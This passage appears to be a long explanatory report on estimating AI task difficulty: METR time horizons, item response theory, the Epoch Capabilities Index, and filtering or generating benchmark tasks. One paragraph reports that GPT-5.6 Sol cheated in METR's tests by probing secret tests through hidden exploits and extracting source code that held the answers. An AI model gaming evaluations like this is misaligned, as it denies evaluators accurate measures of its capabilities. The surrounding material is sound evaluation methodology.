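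Capture-the-flag security contests provide another measure of human time. Teams race to break into deliberately vulnerable programs, and the organizers can record when the first team solves each challenge. This *first-solve time* takes almost no effort to collect, but it doesn't exist for challenges that no team solved. Because it is the fastest result among all the teams, it reflects the best specialists and tends to fall as more teams take part. It also measures elapsed time, which may differ from hours of work because several people may share a challenge or a team may leave it until the easier ones are done. First-solve times can help rank the challenges within a contest, but two hours on this scale aren't equivalent to two hours on METR's.

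### From passes and failures to a horizon

In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, which has 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from the HCAST collection, and 5 from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. The shortest takes a person about a second, and the longest more than 20 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes an eight-hour task that involves writing custom CUDA kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips). Each agent typically attempts each task six to eight times, and automatic graders score every run as a pass or a failure.

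METR then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten hours to twenty. The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 1/2), and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

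Solving the formula for time gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's March 2026 fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. The same curve predicts 96% success on four-minute tasks, 82% on one-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. With the same h and a steeper curve (β = 1), the 80% horizon would be three hours. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability on shorter tasks.

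A 50% horizon reflects average success across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Human working time leaves much of this variation unexplained.

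METR calculates a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, then of tasks within them and of attempts at each task, and refitting the curve each time. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but it treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%.

### The latest estimates

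The original study put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

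METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026, with new results on public models. It added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about one working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Faisal gives no confidence interval but says that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The uncertainty is therefore probably large, and part of the apparent jump from 12 hours could come from the change of tasks.

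The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with its original task suite and 131 days with version 1.1. Errors in the human times seem to matter less. When ErnestScribbler varied how the analysis handled them, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Giving harder tasks to stronger people could still distort the trend by making the longest tasks look shorter than they are, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether METR did this.

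### Why long horizons are hard to measure

Estimating the task length at which an agent fails half the time requires enough tasks that the agent fails. Version 1.1 of the suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

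A few results on the longest tasks can change the estimated horizon substantially. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are 20 tasks of about 16 hours each, and the slope β is 0.6. An agent that passes 12 of them has an implied horizon of about 31 hours. Passing three more would raise that to about 100 hours, roughly triple. With β = 1, the same two results would give 24 and 48 hours, so the estimate also depends on the slope. If an agent passes every task, the suite can't set an upper limit on its horizon.

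The slope depends partly on very easy tasks. The curve predicts almost certain success on them, so a few careless failures make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

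METR also tried other reasonable changes to the analysis:

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Leave out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most models | Lower for most recent models |
| Correct for errors in human times | About 30% lower for frontier models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible | About 20% higher, but anywhere from 0% to 50% is possible |
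| Count every task above 8 hours as 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Less affected |

Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon. Errors in human times push it up because the longest recorded times are disproportionately likely to be overestimates. METR points out that the results generally stay inside the confidence intervals and that the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty. This is a fair defense of the intervals, but not of the single number that most people quote. The version of the curve that best predicted results on unseen task families used one slope for all models and gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours.

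*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which covers questions the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning, also used a suite that lacked long tasks. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming the model would fail them all, cut the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19.

In February, a month after releasing version 1.1 of its task suite, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In May it added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that version. Such a suite can show that an agent is capable of long tasks, but it can't establish the upper bound on ability that some safety arguments need.

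Cheating also complicates estimates of a model's time horizon. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR found that its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

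The obvious solution is to add longer tasks, but timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, even if nobody failed. Estimating the times would take much less work, but judging by METR's own figures, a task estimated at 32 hours could easily take 8 hours or 128.

### Tasks that don't fit the scale

Some tasks take people a long time but are relatively easy for models. Cotra mentions agents that built a web browser, wrote a C compiler and ported a large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but far better than the agents' measured time horizons would suggest. These tasks have unusually precise specifications, so an agent can keep testing its work against them.

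The RE-Bench problems are a similar case inside METR's suite. They require the agent to improve a measurable result, and Claude Opus 4.6 is especially good at such work. It passed every run on three of the five problems and 86% of runs on a fourth, compared with between 0% and 50% for Claude Opus 4.5. When METR leaves out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because of the RE-Bench problems. Training exposure doesn't seem to explain the high scores. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized them.

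A long task may also be many short ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. This distinction is harder to draw for larger projects. Cotra observes that splitting an hour of debugging among several people would be hopeless, while a month-long software project often benefits from being split. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of any size by splitting them up. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would give work that divides easily a lower difficulty.

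Other tasks are quick for people and hard for models. Tasks that require judgment may be among them, though the evidence doesn't show whether the difficulty comes from their length or from the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks METR added in November. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the second task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

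When a task's length depends on knowing the codebase, human working time can overstate or understate how hard the task is for an agent. A project's maintainer might fix a bug in 20 minutes because she remembers which file is responsible, while a contractor might need three hours, most of it spent reading code, which an agent does quickly. This would be a three-hour task on METR's scale, but probably an easy one for its length. If the right fix instead depends on something the maintainers agreed in a meeting and never wrote down, the maintainer still needs 20 minutes, but an agent may have no way to succeed. METR largely avoids tasks of the second kind in its suite by giving people and agents everything they need.

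### Critics and METR's replies

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we can call progress exponential, or one improvement larger than another, only if each step on the scale represents the same amount of capability, as each degree does for temperature. He argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. Hours are equal units of time, but each extra hour of task length, or each doubling, needn't require the same gain in ability.

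*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) supports this with data on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Fithian estimated how difficulty for models rises with the logarithm of human time, rather than assuming a straight line. He partly used item response theory, which estimates difficulty from the models' own results. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His horizons also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

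METR accepts much of this criticism, calling human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for models. It still defends the exponential trend because, for models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That fit justifies using the curve to summarize the measurements, but it doesn't show that ability itself grew exponentially.

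A second criticism is that the horizon doesn't carry over to real jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from the chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

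The gap is large, but it doesn't directly test METR's measurements, because Naam derived the longer horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The 80% level is also very sensitive to impossible or unclear requests. If these make up more than a fifth of the tasks at every length, no agent can reach 80% at any length. And if the companies counted the hours their own staff would need, the same work would look shorter than it does on METR's scale, because those staff already know the code.

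METR has already allowed for gaps of this size. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate every job. Its tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals that a program can check. In follow-up research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged the overall quality of their work instead of grading it automatically. Naam's figures are therefore a good reason not to apply the time horizon to ordinary office or research work, but they don't show that METR mismeasured the tasks in its suite.

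## Difficulty estimated from the results of models

Timing people is slow and expensive, but every benchmark run already produces a list of passes and failures. The simplest measure of difficulty based on that list is the *failure rate*, the share of models that fail a task. However, it depends on which models have tried the task. If six of ten models fail a task and ten stronger models later pass it, the failure rate drops from 60% to 30%, although the task hasn't changed. Missing results can also make tasks look equally difficult when they aren't. If only strong models have tried one task and only weak models have tried another, both can have a failure rate of 50% even though the first is much harder.

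*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that a task's difficulty should depend on both how many models fail it and how capable those models are. The standard method is *item response theory*, which estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from the same table of results. It comes from educational testing, where it lets testers compare students who sat different exams.

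### The two-parameter model

A widely used version gives the probability P that a model passes a task as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's *ability*, b is the task's *difficulty*, and a is the task's *discrimination*, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. A model whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty passes 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% of the time if a = 2. The *one-parameter model*, also known as the Rasch model, gives every task the same discrimination.

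Fitting software searches for the values that best explain the observed results. A task that only strong models solve gets a high b, and a task that weak models pass about as often as strong ones gets a value of a near zero. The predictions depend on θ and b only through their difference, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Researchers set it by convention, for example at the average ability.

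METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and a slope that depends on the agent instead of the task. Fitted difficulty and human time seem to be related, though it isn't clear how closely. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) cites a study in which fitted difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, but Fithian's curve was not straight throughout.

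*CWE-bench* (2026) fits the one-parameter model to 250 security tasks that 11 agents attempted four times each. Because every agent attempted every task equally often, the model ranks agents in the same order as their pass rates, and it is mainly useful for placing agents and tasks on one scale. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the top four agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. Sixty-six tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) have difficulties above the strongest agent's ability, so that agent would probably fail each of them more than half the time.

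### How informative a task is

A result is useful for estimating ability only if a slightly stronger or weaker model would have had a noticeably different chance of success. In the two-parameter model, the rate at which P rises with ability is aP(1 − P). The result itself is a pass or a failure, with variance P(1 − P). Statisticians define the *information* in one result as the square of that rate divided by the variance:

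information = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

The information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. With a = 1, a task that the model passes half the time contributes 0.25. A hundred such tasks contribute 25, which gives a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.20. If the model is three units above the tasks, it passes about 95% of them. Each task contributes only 0.045, and the standard error from a hundred tasks is 0.47. It would take about 550 such tasks to get back to 0.20.

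| Model's ability minus task difficulty | Pass rate, a = 1 | Standard error from 100 tasks, a = 1 | Pass rate, a = 2 | Standard error from 100 tasks, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 88% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | 98% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

The error in a model's estimated ability is the same whether the model is above the tasks' difficulty or equally far below it, so very hard tasks are as uninformative as very easy ones. High discrimination helps only when the model's ability is near the task's difficulty. At a distance of three units, the tasks with high discrimination give estimates less than half as precise as the others do.

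Models' scores are closer together where precision is lower. Two models half a unit apart in ability would score about 50% and 62% on tasks with a = 1 whose difficulty equals the weaker model's ability. On tasks three units easier, they would score 95.3% and 97.1%. All these figures assume that the difficulties are known exactly, but they are always estimated with some error.

### Running fewer tasks

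If a few tasks provide most of the information about a model's ability, evaluators can save money by running only those. In 2024, *tinyBenchmarks* estimated models' scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, from 100 of its questions (less than 1%), with an average error under 2%.

*Adaptive testing* chooses different tasks for each model. The program starts with a rough guess at the model's ability, runs the most informative task for that level, updates the guess and repeats. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* on six safety benchmarks, which consist of single prompts and questions, not agentic tasks. "Ability" here means the tendency to respond safely. In each trial, they fitted the task parameters on some models and ranked ten others.

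On AIR-Bench 2024, adaptive testing reached a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark using six of the 5,694 prompts, or 99.9% fewer. Six random prompts reached 0.73. But 38 random prompts reached 0.93, almost as high as 38 chosen adaptively, so much of the reduction came from redundancy in the benchmark. On three other benchmarks, the reduction was 80% to 95%. Random selection did as well as adaptive testing on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where it reached 0.90 with about 556 questions while adaptive testing reached only 0.82 with 3,000.

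Spagliardi and colleagues also report that fitted abilities separate models whose scores are nearly perfect. On one benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 67 of the 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, and the abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The logistic curve turns small differences between nearly perfect scores into large differences in ability. If all the prompts were alike and had a = 1, going from one unsafe response to two would lower a model's ability by 0.7 units, while going from 43 to 44 would lower it by 0.02. The differences in ability among the very safest models could therefore easily be due to chance.

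For agents, the gain from adaptive testing looks smaller. Ge and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Verified with 30 combinations of model and harness that they had left out of the fit. Before an agent had run any tasks, they made a prediction based on how the same model and the same harness had done in other combinations. That prediction was off by 0.79 units on average, and random selection needed about ten tasks to do as well. By about 40 tasks, there was little difference between the methods.

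*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* tests the simpler rule of keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents passed. At a pass rate of 30% or 70%, P(1 − P) is still 84% of its maximum. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks from seven agentic benchmarks. For the six with cost data, the median cost of testing one agent would fall from about $720 to about $280. The reduced sets ranked agents much as the full benchmarks did, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 and a minimum of 0.87. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the selected tasks also count toward the full score.

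Random subsets of the same size did as well as the filter on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, but on a web-browsing benchmark they averaged only 0.81, compared with 0.92 for the filter. An unlucky random subset could score as low as 0.54. Choosing the hardest tasks worked worst, averaging 0.64. The formula predicts this poor result when almost every agent fails, and the hardest tasks are also the most likely to be broken.

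In the same formula, a task's information depends on the new agent's chance of passing, but the filter uses past agents' average pass rate. A much stronger agent may be nearly certain to pass a task that half of them passed, so the task would give little information about it.

*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) found that selecting tasks only for how informative they are favors very hard tasks that resemble one another, which makes it harder to estimate the score on the full benchmark. The paper's solution is to choose informative tasks at every level of difficulty. Evaluators can also save money on the selected tasks by stopping each run once its outcome is predictable, which cuts agents' steps by 13% to 26% in *EarlyEval*.

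### Predicting difficulty without running the tasks

A newly written task has no results from which to estimate its difficulty. Ge and colleagues predict the difficulty of coding tasks from the task statement, the repository, the tests and the reference solution. A language model rates each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires, and another model turns the text into a list of numbers. A regression then relates these ratings and numbers to the fitted difficulties of tasks that agents have already tried.

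The predictions are scored by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen pass has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. On unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the predictions reached 0.84. A baseline that used only each agent's average pass rate reached 0.72, and a model fitted to the actual results reached 0.945. On SWE-Bench Pro, without learning from any of that benchmark's results, the best predictions reached 0.70, compared with 0.57 for the baseline.

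AUC overstates the quality of such predictions. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) gave every task the same difficulty and still got an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents pass more often than weak ones regardless of the task. They therefore ranked the tasks within each benchmark by predicted difficulty and compared that ranking with the one based on fitted difficulty. Their data cover 5,230 tasks from 17 agentic benchmarks.

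The best predictor had a rank correlation of 0.40 with fitted difficulty, falling to 0.23 on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. If difficulties follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.40 means putting about 64% of pairs of tasks in the right order, and 0.23 means about 58%, compared with 50% by chance. The most useful single signal was how uncertain a small language model was about each next word of a written attempt to reason through the task, but its correlation was only 0.19. Prediction takes about one twenty-fifth of the tokens needed for ten runs per task. It could help a benchmark's maker decide which drafts to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

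As Krsteski and Meyer point out, the fitted difficulty that these methods try to predict also reflects how strict the grader is, how familiar the task is and whether it can be solved at all. For example, b is very high for a task with an impossible test and very low for one whose solution every model has memorized. They suggest checking for tasks whose fitted difficulty is far from what would be expected from their contents. A task that is much harder than expected may be broken, and one that is much easier may be affected by training exposure.

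### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same statistical model can put whole benchmarks on one scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) treat each benchmark as a single task and an AI model's score as its probability of passing. They can then compare two AI models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. They fitted the statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

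The research group Epoch AI applies this method in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that Naam used for his comparison. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to those two. As an example of discrimination at the level of benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, although ARC-AGI has a steeper curve. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models better in that range, but it covers a narrower range. Its expected scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points, compared with 35 for WeirdML.

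In the original study, a single number per model, its estimated ability, predicted scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation between models on average. These abilities also tracked METR's time horizons closely. Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are less reliable. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the data come from the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit then overestimates difficulty. Epoch AI now requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

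Ho and colleagues also tested whether the scale could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so a detection needs further evidence to confirm it. Applied to real scores, the method detected a near doubling of the pace around April 2024.

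The index uses results on whole benchmarks rather than individual tasks, so it loses some detail and can't identify faulty tasks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also double its weight, even though the data would be the same.

### Testing the assumptions

Estimates of task difficulty are less reliable when they come from few agents or from closely related ones. The data in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* include as few as 13 agents for one benchmark. Even if those 13 were independent, a task with a true pass rate of 75% would have an observed pass rate in the 30–70% band about 42% of the time. This does little harm when selecting a subset of tasks, since a task at 75% is still fairly informative, but it is a serious error for anyone who wants to know how hard the task is. Agents are also far from independent. The 497 agents in Krsteski and Meyer's data came from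 216 models, and successive versions from one developer probably share many weaknesses. A task that exposes a shared weakness will seem harder than it would if the agents were more varied.

*Tasks that share an environment.* The model assumes that once we know an agent's ability, its result on one task doesn't help predict its result on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption can be a problem for AI benchmarks. For example, more than a third of SWE-bench's tasks come from Django, and an agent that knows Django well has an advantage on all of them. Suppose 100 matched tasks come in ten groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the ability estimate is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as it would be without the correlation, so the standard error is about 0.28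 instead of the 0.20 we would calculate if we ignored the groups.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general factor explains about half the variance in scores. A second, much weaker factor is associated with good results on agentic tasks and poor results on vision and mathematics. The models that score highest on this second factor are all versions of Claude.

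*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) shows a similar pattern in 34 models. Google's models scored 5.5 points higher on a test of graduate-level science than their SWE-bench Verified scores would predict, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. These gaps are modest, since individual models' scores typically differed from the prediction by 8 points.

A strong general factor doesn't prove that there is one underlying ability. As Epoch AI observes, developers might be improving many unrelated skills at once because customers want all of them, and the scores would look much the same. A model that improves at mathematics should also improve at customer service if both depend on one ability, but if the skills are unrelated, this will hold only as long as developers keep working on both.

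*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) fits four abilities instead of one and predicts left-out scores much better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single index, because the data also include human test takers, who find some puzzles easy that models find hard. Only 6% of the score table was filled in, and repeated fits disagreed about what the four abilities were until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. The evidence for more than one ability is good, but the public data are too sparse to show how many there are. For now, the single index is a reasonable summary for general-purpose models, though Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialized model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

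If a model has only run in its developer's own harness, its results can't show how much of the agent's ability comes from the model. When models and harnesses appear in several combinations, Ge and colleagues estimate an agent's ability as the sum of a part for the model and a part for the harness. For new combinations on SWE-bench Verified, this gave an AUC of 0.93, close to the 0.95 of a fit to the actual results. But using each task's average pass rate already gave 0.85, so known task difficulties account for most of that success. A sum of two fixed numbers also can't represent Liu and Han's finding that the same harness helped one model and hurt another. Ge and colleagues expect this to become a bigger problem as developers train models together with specialized harnesses.

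### New kinds of model

The estimates are least reliable for models unlike those whose results they are based on. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full score from a subset of a benchmark's items, using 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled the old ones, a random sample combined with a regression did better than most of the methods that chose the subset carefully. When the new models were stronger than all the old ones, accuracy dropped sharply, and few methods did better than the plain average over a random sample. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's own correction beat that average consistently, but usually not by much. They conclude that prediction fails when evaluators need it most, which is when they are testing new models of unknown ability.

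A subset of a benchmark's tasks predicts how agents rank more reliably than it predicts their scores on the full benchmark. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, the best subsets explained 90% of the variation in full scores when only the agent was new, but 65% when the harness was new as well. On the web-browsing benchmark, predictions for a new harness were worse than guessing the average score every time. The rank correlation still stayed around 0.9. On Terminal-Bench, it also stayed high over three and a half months, during which 17 new types of harness appeared. A subset can therefore support a claim that one agent is better than another even when it can't support a claim that the agent would solve, say, 70% of the full benchmark.

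Even the rankings depend on the selected tasks being neither trivial nor impossible for new agents. After a large jump in capability, tasks of medium difficulty become easy, and their information falls as in the table above. The paper recommends running the full benchmark from time to time and choosing a new subset if the rank correlation between the current subset's results and the full results falls below 0.75.

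## Setting a benchmark's difficulty to a target

A task gives the most information about a model that passes it about half the time, so a benchmark's makers want tasks close to the level of the models they plan to test. They can write many candidate tasks and discard those that current models solve, or they can adjust a task generator until some model's pass rate hits a target. Both methods measure difficulty by how often models fail, so makers can mistake a broken task for a hard one.

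### Discarding the tasks that models solve

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 academic questions from early 2025, made this kind of filter well known. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the questions from nearly 1,000 experts and offered $500,000 in prizes. Several frontier models attempted each question before the expert could submit it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then selected and improved the best of these.

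When Humanity's Last Exam came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say these scores were low "partially by design". The scores were above zero because models' answers vary between runs. A model that answers a question correctly one time in three will fail a single attempt two times out of three, and the question then stays in the exam. Small changes near zero are therefore weak evidence of progress. About a year later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 40% on the exam's text questions.

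The filter also concentrates broken questions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are broken and the models always fail them. Suppose the models also fail 20% of the 900 valid candidates, or 180. The filter keeps 280 questions, and 100 of those, about 36%, are broken. If a share b of the candidates is broken and models fail a share f of the valid ones, then

share of kept questions that are broken = b / (b + (1 − b)f)

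The share of kept questions that are broken rises as models improve. With the same proportion of broken candidates, 18% of the kept questions would be broken if models failed half of the valid candidates, but 69% would be if models failed only 5% of them. Human review would lower the 36% in the earlier example to 12% if reviewers caught three-quarters of the broken questions and rejected no valid ones.

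Humanity's Last Exam still had many faulty questions after two rounds of expert review. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions with experts and models. They accepted 668 as released, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. The number of repairs overstates the problem because some corrected only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The models' scores give a better estimate. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the text questions whose wording or answer had changed and 10 points on all text questions. The ratio of these gains implies that about 26% of the text questions had a faulty wording or answer, and most of the other models' scores give nearly the same figure. Some of the unsettled questions are probably faulty too, so the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to about half.

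The repaired questions were also easier. GPT-5.2 solved 52% of them, compared with about 40% of the others. The filter would produce this pattern, since an easy question passes it only if something is wrong with the question. But models also helped find and repair the faults, which may have biased the corrected answers toward the ones models tend to give.

Broken questions are more common among those that models fail, so checking those first is efficient. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The check found two wrong answer keys in an exam with 25 such questions. The other flagged questions were hard, needed an image or depended on another question. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified similarly examined only the tasks that o3 often failed.

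A looser filter also reduces the share of broken questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions from a workshop, accepted a question if at most three of five models solved it. If a filter like that kept 60% of the valid candidates in the example above, 16% of the kept questions would be broken instead of 36%. The organizers also sent every question that no model had solved back to its authors for another review.

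### The bias against the filter models

Filtering out the questions that certain models solve lowers those models' scores more than the scores of equally good models. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 valid questions, 45 of them the same. If the benchmark's makers discard every question the first model solved, 40 remain. The second model solves 15 of these, or 38%, while the first solves none, except any it gets by luck when it is run again.

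Using several models as the filter spreads the handicap among them but doesn't remove it. If both models in the example served as the filter, 25 questions would remain and both would score zero, so a third model of the same ability would look much better than either. Related models probably share part of the handicap, since they tend to fail the same tasks. Comparing the scores of filter models with those of later models therefore overstates progress. A benchmark's makers can at least mark which models they used as the filter. They could also leave those models out of the published rankings.

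### Adjusting the generator

The other approach feeds models' results back to the system that writes the tasks. An early example is *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024), built at Stanford for single questions rather than agentic tasks. GPT-4 Turbo proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each, weaker models answer them, and GPT-4 Turbo receives the scores before proposing the next five. After eight rounds, the system picks the topic with the best weighted sum of three measures: difficulty, defined as the best model's error rate; how widely the models' scores spread; and how much their ranking differs from rankings on older benchmarks.

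AutoBencher searches for high difficulty without aiming for a specific level. On the history topics it found, the best model missed 44% of the questions, compared with 10% on existing history tests. This kind of search favors questions with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to them are marked as mistakes. Human annotators judged 7.2% of the history answer keys to be wrong, so wrong keys could account for up to a sixth of the best model's misses.

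*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes BeTaL, an iterative method that aims for a chosen pass rate. It starts with a generator whose tasks depend on a list of parameters. For airline tasks in the style of τ-bench, these include the number of actions (1 to 6), passengers (1 to 3) and bags (0 to 3), and whether the trip is a return.

1. A *designer model* reads a description of the environment, the parameters and the target pass rate, and picks a value for each parameter.
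2. A simulator generates a small set of tasks with known solutions from those values.
3. The *target model* attempts the tasks.
4. The program calculates the gap, which is the absolute difference between the measured and target pass rates. It adds the parameters and the result to the designer's next prompt.
5. After ten rounds, the program returns the parameters that gave the smallest gap.

Dsouza and colleagues used o4-mini as the target model and set four target pass rates: 25% (hard), 50% (medium), 75% (easy) and 90% (trivial). Besides the airline tasks, they generated arithmetic puzzles and puzzles about pieces moving on a grid. They then measured the gap again on a larger set of new tasks. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The last row shows a random search that often returns to parameters that worked well earlier.

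| Designer | Arithmetic | Grid puzzles | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
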